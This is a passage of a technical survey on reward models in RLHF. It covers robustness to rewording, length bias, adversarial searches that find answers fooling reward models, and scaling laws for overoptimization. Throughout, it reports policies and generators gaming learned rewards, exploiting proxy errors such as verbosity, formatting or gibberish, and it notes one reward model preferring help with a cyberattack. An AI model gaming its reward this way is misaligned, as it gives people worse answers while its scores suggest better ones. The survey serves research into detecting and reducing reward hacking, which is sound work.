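Length is a harder case because it is partly a legitimate reason to prefer an answer. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), which reviews earlier evidence, reports that longer answers are slightly over-represented among the preferred answers in training data, and that policy training amplifies this skew. But *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) cautions that people often favor more detailed answers, and that some prompts ask for them. A reward model that favors longer answers therefore isn't necessarily wrong, and removing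 all correlation between length and score may remove part of what people wanted.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) deals with this by also asking people. A language model rewrites answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, and people judge 100 pairs of original and rewritten answers for each feature. "Skew" is how often the reward model prefers the exaggerated version. The "miscalibration rate" is how often it disagrees with the majority of people, not how well calibrated its probabilities are. Both measures are necessary. If the model and the majority each pick the longer version in 60 of 100 pairs, the model has no excess preference for length, yet it could disagree with the majority on as many as 80 pairs.

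Stable scores don't guarantee good judgment either. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) tested two process reward models, which score the steps of an argument as well as its conclusion. Rephrasing or padding the argument changed most scores by less than 0.1. But one model often gave high scores to an argument for a different question, and many arguments with invented reasoning also kept high scores. These models seem mostly free of the biases toward length and style, but still unreliable at finding errors.

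*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) also distinguishes stability from accuracy, for models that judge whether a robot has carried out an instruction. In one test, rewording the instruction changed some general-purpose models' scores from failure to success, or the reverse, for more than half of the recorded attempts. Models trained specifically to give rewards were much more stable, and size alone did not produce the same stability.

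### Training reward models to ignore form

The researchers behind *reWordBench* also tried to fix the problem. They trained a reward model on conversations with human ratings, and added a paraphrase y′ of each answer y. With s as the human rating, the loss for each example is

(r(x, y) − s)² + α · (r(x, y) − r(x, y′))².

The first term makes the score match the rating, and the second penalizes any difference between the scores of an answer and its paraphrase. They set α to 10. The table gives accuracy on the original pairs and then on the transformed ones.

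| Category | Ordinary training | With paraphrase consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 90.5% → 82.6% |
| Harder chat | 70.6% → 54.1% | 66.4% → 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 78.9% → 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 65.9% | 84.9% → 69.1% |

On harder chat questions, the loss of accuracy shrank from 16.6 points to 8.7, but more than half of that improvement came from lower accuracy on the original pairs. Accuracy on the transformed pairs, which matters more, rose by only 3.6 points. On safety, accuracy on the transformed pairs fell. A likely reason is that the training conversations had no explicit safety examples.

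The training also helped with changes it never included. On reasoning, the loss from transformations other than paraphrasing fell from 21.9 points to 16.6, although the loss from paraphrasing rose slightly. In best-of-64 sampling, the answers chosen by the new reward model beat those chosen by the ordinary model in up to 59% of comparisons. Llama 3 was the judge, and language models used as judges tend to favor longer answers. When the researchers kept only pairs of nearly equal length, the new model still won 52% to 58% of the time.

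Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, ask a language model which features of an answer should matter, such as factual accuracy and relevance, instead of listing the features a reward model should ignore. The language model then rewrites answers to make one of these features better or worse, and each rewrite forms a new training comparison with its original.

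They also take two answers and attach them to an unrelated question. Both are now useless, so they label the pair a tie. For a score difference Δ, the loss on a tie is

−½ · (log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)),

which is smallest when Δ is zero. If a reward model still prefers one of the answers, for example because it is longer or has more headings, this loss pushes the two scores together. The method, called Crome, therefore needs no list of misleading features.

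Crome raised accuracy on RewardBench from 81.2% to 87.8% with a 9-billion-parameter model that compares two answers directly. An earlier method called RRM, which adds comparisons with answers to other prompts, reached 82.5%. Most of Crome's lead over RRM came from safety and reasoning. On harder chat questions, Crome did worse than RRM in three of the six combinations of base model and training method.

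Srivastava and colleagues reproduced 23 of the *reWordBench* transformations, and Crome was more accurate than its rivals on 21 of them. But its accuracy fell by 19.8% relative to the original benchmark, compared with 21.5% for RRM, so Crome already had much of its advantage on the original answers.

The best-of-n results are similar. GPT-4 compared the answers Crome chose with those an ordinary reward model chose. Crome won 28% of the comparisons and lost 14% at n = 4, and won 45% and lost 22% at n = 32. Both figures rose because there were fewer ties. At every n, Crome won about two thirds of the comparisons that weren't ties. It chose better answers, but its advantage showed no sign of growing as selection became stronger, up to n = 32.

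### Training a generator to find failures

A search can find failures that the designers of a fixed list of transformations did not think of. The smallest step toward a search is to use the reward model's rankings to guide the rewording. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) does this by rewriting answers until the ranking reverses or the attempts run out. It starts only from pairs that the reward model ranked correctly, so every reversal counts as a new error and rewording cannot correct an old one.

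Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, search more freely. Their method, Adv-RM, uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to write answers that the target reward model scores highly and a second reward model scores low. The gap between the two scores replaces human judgment during the search, because asking people about every candidate would be too expensive. (Disagreement between reward models also serves as a measure of uncertainty, although it says little about the quality of ordinary answers.)

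The method worked on three leading reward models with 27, 70 and 340 billion parameters. A search counted as successful if the target model scored the new answer higher than an ordinary one but the judge preferred the ordinary one. With human judges, the success rates were 100%, 83% and 79%, based on about 50 pairs for each model. The failures differed between models; the largest, for example, overrated some answers that had no punctuation. Few of the answers that worked against one model also worked against another.

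Automated judges were less reliable than people at confirming these failures. For the 70-billion-parameter reward model, people confirmed 83% of the failures, while one language model confirmed 71% and another 24%. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that the answers may mislead the automated judges too. If so, a study that relies on such a judge will underestimate how often reward models fail.

To repair a reward model, the researchers added about 1,000 of the misleading answers they had found to its training data. They paired each one with an ordinary answer and labeled the ordinary answer as better. They then trained a new reward model from scratch and searched again. The search succeeded less often after the first round and no longer worked after the second.

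Policies trained with the repaired reward models kept improving on their starting point for two to three times as many steps as those trained with ordinary ones. Their peak quality was only slightly higher, so the main benefit is that they decline later. The reward models' accuracy on RewardBench rose from 83.3% to 84.0%. The procedure takes three times as much computation as ordinary training. Adding more than about 1,000 examples made the resulting policies worse, perhaps because the examples are too alike.

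The gains therefore hold when the same search is repeated, but this doesn't show that they would hold against other searches. Adv-RM can't find an answer that both of its reward models overrate, so all such errors could remain even after two rounds in which it finds nothing. Other methods search among answers that Adv-RM doesn't cover, and Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) found in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* that even meaningless text can outscore good reference answers on a top-ranked reward model.

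### Using a reward model against itself

*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) describes REFORM, a method that finds a reward model's errors without using a second reward model. A policy trained to give good answers writes a new answer, while the reward model's scores steer the choice of words toward a low score. The policy is meant to keep the answer good, so a low score should be an error. Another policy, trained on reversed preferences, produces bad answers with high scores. REFORM keeps the failures that reverse a ranking and adds them to the training data with the right labels.

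Whether these are errors depends on what the reward model is supposed to measure. In one example, the user asks for help with a cyberattack. The reward model scores a refusal with scrambled spelling and capitals at −1.2 and an answer that helps the user at 2.1. If harmlessness is all that matters, this ranking is wrong. But the refusal is badly written, and Pathmanathan and Huang's automated judges checked only how harmful the answers were.

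REFORM needed only about 10% more training pairs. The researchers tested the retrained models on answers they had altered by adding padding or by repeating, misspelling or capitalizing harmful words. The models held up better than before on average, but slightly worse when the words were capitalized. Accuracy on unaltered pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on another. With 512 test pairs each, these differences are within sampling noise.

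Retraining from scratch was important. When Pathmanathan and Huang instead fine-tuned the existing reward model on the new examples alone, its accuracy on the second dataset fell to 51.5%, barely above chance. This suggests that developers may not be able to fix a reward model with a quick round of fine-tuning each time someone finds a failure.

The evidence that gains last is weaker for REFORM than for Adv-RM. The four alterations are a fixed test, and a model that resists them might still fail if a new search targeted its remaining weaknesses. Pathmanathan and Huang don't claim that their models are robust in general, and they doubt that any method could generate every possible failure as text.

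### Choosing the cases where reward models disagree

Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, search among ordinary answers instead of creating strange ones. They took 1,000 prompts, collected five answers to each from a pool of 20 language models, and scored everything with ten reward models. For each pair of reward models A and B, they then looked for the two answers a₁ and a₂ to the same prompt with the largest value of

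|[A(a₁) − A(a₂)] − [B(a₁) − B(a₂)]|.

If reward model A scores the first answer 0.6 higher than the second, and reward model B scores the second 0.5 higher than the first, the value is 1.1. Luo and colleagues kept the ten cases with the largest values for each of the 45 pairs of reward models, and a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged all 450.

The ranking differed greatly from the one on RewardBench 2, a newer and harder version of RewardBench. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which leads that benchmark, came last of the ten and agreed with the judge in 24.9% of its cases. An older model from the same developer, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, came first with 91.6%. Even the small DeBERTa model that LeVine and colleagues tested in 2023 did better than the RewardBench 2 leader, with 36.7%.

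The last model could still be right about most answers, because the method selects cases where two reward models strongly disagree. When they choose opposite answers, exactly one of them agrees with the judge, so the ten agreement rates average almost exactly 50%. A rate of 25% means that the judge usually sides with the other model in the sharpest disagreements between that model and the other nine. It is little evidence of how the model does on the great majority of answers, on which all ten may agree.

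How the scores are rescaled may also affect the result. Luo and colleagues set each reward model's lowest score to 0 and its highest to 1, so a single extreme score can squeeze a model's other scores together and change which cases the method selects.

Other checks support the ranking. It stayed much the same in five runs with different prompts and answers, while rankings based on the same number of randomly chosen cases varied widely. Three researchers also judged 200 of the cases, and their majority verdict matched Claude's 94.5% of the time. Agreement was lower in the Adv-RM study, probably because its answers came from a generator trained to produce misleading ones, while the answers here came from ordinary language models.

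Reward models can evidently err toward short answers as well as toward long ones, the usual form of length bias. Some reward models preferred the shorter answer where the judge wanted more explanation. In one case, both answers correctly explain that lemmings don't follow each other off cliffs, and the judge preferred the fuller one. Some of these errors are close to matters of taste.

Luo and colleagues also fine-tuned a reward model on 4,500 cases selected in this way. Its overall score on RewardBench 2 rose from 56.8% to 59.9%. Accuracy improved by 4.5 points on mathematics but fell by 5.4 points in the "Focus" category and by 1.6 points on safety. The overall gain shows that contested cases are useful training data, but RewardBench 2 is a fixed benchmark, so the result doesn't show whether a new search for disagreements would find fewer errors.

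### Whether ordinary training reaches the same failures

A search can find failures that a policy might never reach in training. Bukharin and colleagues compared a search method, Adv-RM, with ordinary reinforcement learning continued for three times as many steps as gave the best policy. In a simulation where another reward model replaced human judgment, they counted severe failures, meaning answers that the target reward model rated above average and the simulated judge rated about two standard deviations below average. Adv-RM found one for every test prompt, while the over-trained policy produced one for about 1% of prompts. The over-trained policy's answers often remained good, with minor quirks such as too much formatting.

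The difference was smaller with the three leading reward models and human judges, where the over-trained policies fooled the target 18% to 24% of the time, compared with 79% to 100% for Adv-RM. Ordinary training also exposes real errors, but they are fewer and usually milder.

The KL penalty helps to explain why. With the penalty, a kind of answer with starting probability p must score about β · log(1/p) points higher than the policy's other answers before it becomes as common as all of them combined. At β = 0.1, that lead is only 0.7 points for a quirk as rare as the fabricated citations in the earlier example, but 20 points for a passage of garbled text with a starting probability of e^(−200), which is plausible for a few dozen very unlikely words. Training is therefore much more likely to exploit a small error on a fairly common kind of answer than a very large error on a very strange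 one. A weaker penalty reduces this protection, and so does a starting policy that already produces some of the strange answers.

Still, training on the extreme failures delayed the decline of ordinary policies, so the two kinds of failure must have something in common. Part of the benefit may come from teaching the reward model that unusual answers are generally bad. RRM's mismatched answers never fooled the target reward model in Bukharin and colleagues' simulation, yet adding them to the training data also made policy training more stable. Adv-RM's examples worked even better, which suggests that correcting the particular errors a search finds also helps.

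## Optimization experiments with a simulated human judge

A developer wants to know how good a policy's answers are after it has trained against a reward model, and whether training should have stopped sooner. Measuring this directly would require people to judge large numbers of answers from many points in many training runs, because the differences are small and people often disagree. Few researchers can afford this, so most use a second reward model instead of human judges.

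### How the experiment works

1. Researchers choose a large reward model, the gold model, and treat its scores as the truth.
2. A starting policy writes pairs of answers to many prompts. In each pair, the gold model marks the answer it scores higher as preferred.
3. A smaller reward model, the proxy, trains on these labels. It never sees the gold scores themselves.
4. The researchers optimize the policy against the proxy, by best-of-n sampling or by reinforcement learning.
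5. Along the way, the gold model scores the policy's answers too, and the researchers plot both scores against the KL divergence from the starting policy.

The gold model stands in for people, and the proxy stands in for a real reward model. Researchers usually make the gold model much larger than the proxy. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that they do this because human preferences are too complex for a network of limited size to capture.

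Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) introduced the design at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Their gold model was InstructGPT's reward model, with 6 billion parameters, and their proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. The policy had 1.2 billion parameters in most runs. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs, and the researchers held out 10% for testing. They shifted all scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of 1. For reinforcement learning they used PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard RLHF algorithm, mostly without a KL penalty.

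On average, the proxy score kept rising as optimization went on, while the gold score rose and then fell. Single prompts can behave quite differently. On the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a 12-million-parameter proxy with n = 10 picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With n = 100 it picked an answer about a tornado, with a higher proxy score and a gold score of −0.34. With n = 30,000 it picked a pothole, which had a slightly higher gold score than the sponge.

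### Two formulas and their peaks

Gao and colleagues found that the average gold score R follows a simple curve when they measure distance as d = √KL:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the method and the proxy. (This β is unrelated to the coefficient of the KL penalty.) Roughly, α sets how fast the gold score rises and β how strongly it bends down. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. It still fit when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, which is better evidence than a close fit to the data used to choose it. The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right very close to that point.

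The gold score peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β), where the score is α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, so the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the score is βd.

This example uses α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n, and α = 0.6 and β = 0.24 for reinforcement learning. The values are invented, but they give curves of the right general shape.

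| KL (nats) | d | n needed | Gold score, best-of-n | Gold score, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 2 | 147 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| 9 | 3 | 22,000 | 0.75 | 1.01 |
| 16 | 4 | 24 million | 0.00 | 1.07 |
| 36 | 6 | – | – | 1.02 |
| 100 | 10 | – | – | 0.47 |

With best-of-n, the gold score peaks at 4 nats (n = 147). The curve is flat around the peak, with gold scores of 0.90 at n = 16 and 0.95 at n = 1,000, so a developer who picks a moderately wrong n loses little. With reinforcement learning, the gold score reaches its peak of 1.08 at about 20 nats, and all of the gain is gone at 148 nats.

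The same KL divergence doesn't mean the same amount of optimization in both methods. Best-of-n searches close to the starting policy, whereas each step of reinforcement learning modifies the result of the previous one, and some of the changes affect neither score. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL divergence to compare methods. When they plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

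### What moves the peak

Larger proxies did better. In reinforcement learning, α was about the same for all proxy sizes, while β fell roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. The peak depends exponentially on α/β, so even a modest reduction in β changes it a lot. In the example, lowering β from 0.24 to 0.20 moves the peak from 20 nats to 55 and raises the gold score there from 1.08 to 1.48.

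More training data also raised the gold score and narrowed its gap to the proxy score, but Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for this effect. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than guessing, which gives a loss of 0.693. Repeating the same data barely helped. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.686 and four passes gave 0.684, while a single pass over 8,000 comparisons gave 0.655.

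Policy size had little effect on overoptimization. A policy with 6 billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its two scores was almost the same. The experiment compared only these two sizes, both small by current standards. Gao and colleagues also warn that their policies were too weak to manipulate a reward model on purpose, and that the formulas may not hold for policies that can.

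The most surprising result was that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, whatever the size of the KL penalty. A penalty made the policy settle earlier on the same curve, much as stopping the run early would have. It also raised the proxy score at a given distance without raising the gold score, so the proxy became a more misleading guide to quality. The researchers caution that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

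As with the winner's curse, independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy would slow the gold score's rise but not reverse it. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the slower rise, which α reflects, to noise, and most of the downward bend, which β reflects, to distribution shift as the policy moves away from the answers the proxy was trained on. This is an interpretation of the curves, and noise with a different distribution could also bend them downward.

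If the proxy fails because its data are out of date, fresh data should help. Suppose a developer splits the distance d into k equal rounds and trains a new proxy at the start of each one. Each round then gains (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and together the k rounds gain

d(α − β log d) + βd log k.

In the example, four rounds would add 1.49 to the peak score of 1.08. The calculation assumes that every new proxy has the same α and β and that the distances add up. It can't hold for very large k, because the predicted improvement would be unlimited.

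### The same rise and fall in other methods

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that overoptimization also occurs with DPO, even though it uses no separate reward model. They trained policies with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two relatives, IPO and SLiC, which replace the Bradley–Terry loss with other functions of the same log ratios. They tried seven strengths of the KL constraint for each method. They had GPT-4 compare the results with the summaries in the dataset, and used the win rate in place of the gold score.

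With all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved further from its starting point. Policies with a loose constraint were often best after seeing only a quarter of the data, and got worse over the rest of the first pass through it. The smallest policy declined almost at once. The largest was more robust, and with IPO it showed little or no decline.

Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fit these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in d = √KL, which is essentially their best-of-n formula, fit about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. The data therefore support measuring distance as √KL, but don't show which of the two formulas is right.

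Rafailov and colleagues argue that the decline occurs because very different policies can fit the same comparisons equally well. For example, a prompt might have three possible answers. One person prefers the first to the second, another prefers the reverse, and nobody has judged the third. The loss is lowest whenever the first two are equally probable. A policy can achieve this by giving each of them 50%, or by giving each the same tiny probability and putting nearly all its probability on the third. In a small artificial task, all three methods moved a substantial share of the probability to sequences outside the training data.

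The pattern also appears when the reward comes from a rubric, a list of criteria for grading an answer. In a medical experiment in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the proxy and gold scores both rose until about training step 240, when the gold score peaked at 31.2%. By step 600, the proxy score had reached 72%, while the gold score was below its peak. The gold tasks came from a different source than the training tasks, so prompt shift probably also contributed.

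### How much robustness more data can buy

Gao and colleagues left open how the achievable gold score depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a limit from a simplified model. There is a large stock of possible answers, and each has a gold reward drawn independently from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Any given answer is relevant to a prompt with probability p. The developer has M comparisons, chosen without knowledge of the rewards, and may move the policy by at most K nats. The starting policy picks relevant answers without regard to reward. The average improvement Δ over the starting policy then satisfies

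Δ ≤ σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The limit holds however the developer trains the proxy, and with exact labels as well as noisy ones.

The proof bounds the improvement twice and keeps the smaller bound. One bound comes from the distance. A standard inequality in information theory limits how much a policy can raise an average by moving K nats. For any positive number t, it gives

tΔ ≤ K + log(average of e^(t(R − μ)) under the starting policy),

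where R is the reward of the chosen answer and μ the mean reward. For a bell curve the last term is at most t²σ²/2, so Δ ≤ K/t + tσ²/2. The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). This explains why the gold score in Gao and colleagues' experiments at first grew roughly in proportion to √KL.

The other bound comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and about 2pM of those are relevant to a given prompt. The developer knows nothing about the remaining answers, so picking one of them gains nothing on average. The best policy picks the top answer among the 2pM, and the highest of N draws from a bell curve is on average at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean. The 1 in the formula covers prompts for which the data contain few or no relevant answers.

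The limit can't be improved by more than a constant factor, because the developer can come that close to it by taking about √(2M) answers, comparing every pair to get a complete ranking, and choosing the highest-ranked relevant answer. With noisy labels, ranking the answers by their share of wins works almost as well.

The square root of a logarithm grows very slowly. With σ = 1, p = 0.01 and M = 300,000, the data allow an improvement of at most 4.17 standard deviations. Doubling the data raises this limit by 4%, and ten times as much data raises it by 12%. Doubling the limit would take about 65 quadrillion comparisons. More data also lets the developer move the policy further. Each doubling adds only about 0.7 nats, but in best-of-n sampling that is enough to double n.

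The formula describes a ceiling and doesn't predict a decline. In this model, the ideal proxy gives each answer its expected reward given the comparisons, and optimizing against that proxy never lowers the expected gold score. The declines in real experiments must therefore come from training that doesn't make the best use of the proxy's data. Better training methods might recover some of that loss without new labels.

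To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The gold model labeled between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each of 128 new prompts, they sampled 8,192 answers and looked for the n that gave the highest gold score. They also tried "tilting", which reweights the sampled answers by the exponential of their proxy score to approximate ideal reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. They then fitted the peak gold score to several functions of M. The table gives R², the share of the variation that each function explains, for seven of their ten settings.

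| Proxy | Labels | Optimization | √log M | log M | √M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Exact | Best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 |
| 0.6B | Exact | Tilting | 0.991 | 0.988 | 0.795 |
| 0.6B | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 |
| 0.6B | Noisy | Tilting | 0.947 | 0.949 | 0.767 |
| 1.7B | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 |
| 1.7B | Noisy | Tilting | 0.953 | 0.948 | 0.734 |
| 4B | Exact | Tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 |

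The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to √M or M, but they are much weaker evidence for √log M over log M. With the smallest proxy, a statistical test found no reliable difference between the two, and with noisy labels log M fit slightly better. With exact labels and the two larger proxies, the test favored √log M.

The two functions are hard to tell apart because log M only runs from 6.4 to 12.6 in this experiment, and its square root is almost a straight line over that range. If both curves pass through the same endpoints, they never differ by more than about 4% of the total rise. Returns diminish sharply under both functions, but the difference between them would matter for large datasets. With a thousand times more data, √log M predicts a further gain of 85% of the rise seen in the experiment, and log M predicts 111%.

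The agreement with theory is also looser than the fits suggest. The theory assumes that comparing two answers reveals nothing about any other answer, but the test prompts and their answers were all new, so any improvement had to come from generalization. The theory therefore applies only if its "answers" stand for broad kinds of answer that recur across prompts. For the four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined, the gold scores also had a longer tail on the low side instead of a bell shape.

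M grew by adding prompts, each with 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. A developer with the same number of comparisons spread over far more prompts might see a different curve. Aouad and colleagues also didn't train any policies. Tilting can only select from answers that the starting policy already wrote, so the experiment couldn't reach the very improbable answers that a long training run might produce.

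### Retraining the proxy as the policy moves

If an outdated proxy causes the decline, a developer could try to update it without paying for new labels. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) does this by reweighting the old comparisons. When a proxy can't match the judge everywhere, ordinary training finds the best overall fit for the starting policy's answers. After the policy has changed, a different fit would be better, and ordinary training on more data from the starting policy won't find it.

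The correction gives each comparison the weight

w = [π(y⁺|x) · π(y⁻|x)] / [π₀(y⁺|x) · π₀(y⁻|x)],

where π is the current policy, π₀ the starting policy, and y⁺ and y⁻ the preferred and rejected answers. If the current policy is twice as likely as the starting policy to write each answer, the pair counts four times. With unlimited data, this makes the proxy as good on the current policy's answers as its size allows.

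With limited data, a few pairs with very large weights can outweigh all the others. If two answers have 100 tokens each and every token has become 10% more likely, the pair's weight is 1.1^200, or about 190 million. Ackermann and colleagues therefore cap the weight at 10 and raise the result to the power 0.001. This leaves almost no correction, since the pair's weight drops to about 1.002.

In practice, they train the policy on 100,000 answers, retrain the proxy with the new weights, and repeat. They also measure the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the original one. The table shows how often the gold model rated the trained policy's answer above a reference answer. Pythia and Qwen are open families of language models.

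| Task | Policy | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Corrected, two stages | Corrected, three stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summaries | Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summaries | Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Summaries | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Chat | Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

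The gains are large on summaries and small on chat, but most of the improvement may not come from the reweighting. In a separate run with the smallest policy, ordinary training won 59.6% of comparisons and the full three-stage method won 71.7%. Keeping the original proxy and changing only the KL penalty gave 67.5%, about two thirds of the improvement. The remaining 4.2 points are based on one run per method, and ordinary training had a standard deviation of 2.7 points between runs in the main experiment. Raising the exponent from 0.001 to 0.03, which makes the reweighting much stronger, had no consistent effect.

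The effect of the penalty fits an observation that Gao and colleagues couldn't explain. PPO limits how far each update moves the policy from its recent version, and in their experiments this limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than a penalty on distance from the starting policy. Weakening the ordinary penalty also helped in Ackermann and colleagues' tests, but less than their full method did. Both the strength of the penalty and the policy it refers to seem to matter.

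### When the judge is a learned model too

All these gold scores come from networks that can make mistakes, but the rise and fall isn't an artifact of those mistakes, since it also appears with human judges. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier OpenAI study, people compared summaries from policies that had been optimized by different amounts. Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, people's preferences fell short of the reward model's predictions, and eventually people tended to prefer the summaries it scored lower.

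Simulations reproduce this decline with some judges but not others. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a framework for testing training methods with simulated feedback, compared three sources of preferences, using each for both training and evaluation. The win rate rose and then fell with human judges, and also with a pool of 13 simulated judges whose labels the researchers flipped 25% of the time during training. With a single GPT-4 prompt as the judge, the win rate did not decline, and best-of-1,024 sampling looked much better than PPO, although people slightly preferred PPO's answers.

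The single GPT-4 judge agreed with people about as often as people agree with each other, so a high agreement rate doesn't make a judge suitable for these experiments. The researchers suspect the judge was too consistent. Human judgments vary, which makes the training data noisier and the resulting reward model worse. But noise can't be the whole explanation, since Gao and colleagues saw a clear decline with perfectly consistent labels. This may be because their proxies were as small as 3 million parameters and they pushed optimization much further.

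Simulation did better at comparing training methods. *AlpacaFarm* found a correlation of 0.98 between its simulated judges' rankings of methods and people's rankings. A simulated judge can therefore show which method is better while giving a poor idea of when to stop.

Errors shared by the gold model and the proxy are a more serious problem. Suppose that during training the real quality of the answers falls by 0.3, while the answers sound more confident, which both models overrate by 0.6. The answers also pick up a quirk that only the proxy overrates, by 0.9. The proxy score rises by 1.2 and the gold score by 0.3. The experiment would correctly show that the proxy exaggerates, but the gold score would indicate an improvement where people would see a decline. The 2023 conference version of *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* acknowledges this and says the method gives only a lower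 bound on overoptimization. The underestimate probably grows as the proxy approaches the gold model in size.

The gold model's errors can also have the opposite effect and exaggerate the decline. An optimized policy's answers may be as unfamiliar to the gold model as to the proxy, and the gold model may score them too low because they are unusual. These experiments can't separate the two effects without human judgments.

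This worry is not just theoretical, because some gold models have known weaknesses. Ackermann and colleagues used a version of Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B as their gold model, the explicit model that lost 16 points of accuracy on paraphrased text in *reWordBench*. When they repeated the experiment with GPT-4.1 nano as the judge, three-stage training still beat ordinary training, by 70.4% to 57.0%. The gain is therefore unlikely to depend on one model's quirks, although GPT-4.1 nano, like the first judge, both labeled the training data and graded the results.

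Many studies also rely on the same few judges. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) and the 2023 study of ensembles used the same 7-billion-parameter gold model, so a peculiarity of that model could affect both. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), the gold model and the proxies come from the same model family, and the researchers acknowledge that this may account for part of the advantage they measured. Aouad and colleagues avoided that problem by pairing a Llama-based gold model with Qwen proxies, but models from different developers can still learn similar errors from similar data.

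Some experiments start from human labels instead. Lambert's textbook describes one that Anthropic researchers published in 2022. They split a set of preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimized a policy against one of the models. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains in that model's score no longer carried over to the other's. Comparing the two scores shows when the policy begins to exploit errors specific to one half of the data, but it can't reveal errors that both models learned, for example because the labelers preferred confident answers.

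One experiment in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) uses no gold model. The researchers trained a reward model on UltraFeedback, saved the policy at several points during training, and compared the saved versions with one another. They converted the win rates into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess, to get a curve of quality over time. People could judge these comparisons, since they would only have to choose between two answers, but each additional point on the curve would require a new round of judgments.

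## What answers drift toward when a learned reward is optimized

Curves of proxy and gold scores show when answers stop improving, but not how they are changing. Wang and colleagues list long-windedness, agreement with the user and heavy formatting among the traits that optimization amplifies, and argue that these traits spread because a policy can produce them more easily than better reasoning. Length is the easiest to measure and the most studied.

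### How much of the gain was length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter policies against reward models on three tasks: answering web questions, answering technical questions and holding conversations. Reinforcement learning made the answers longer on all three. The preference data came from human judgments for the web questions and from Stack Exchange upvotes for the technical questions. For the conversations, it came from a language model that had written deliberately better and worse answers.

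To find out how much of the higher reward came from length, the researchers sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward in each bin before and after training. Suppose short answers always score 1 and long ones 2. If training raises the share of long answers from 20% to 80%, the average reward rises from 1.2 to 1.8, even though neither kind scores higher than before. Only gains within bins therefore count as coming from something other than length.

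| | Web questions | Technical questions | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over starting policy, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over starting policy, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate over starting policy, longest of 8 samples | 48% | 57% | 52% |

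The 2% is unreliable because hardly any answers to web questions were as short after training as before, which left few length bins to compare. With a KL penalty three times as strong, the lengths overlapped more and the share was 15%. The technical answers were already close to the length limit, so they had less room to grow. The method also counts any useful detail in a longer answer as a gain from length, so it doesn't show that the other 98% was worthless.

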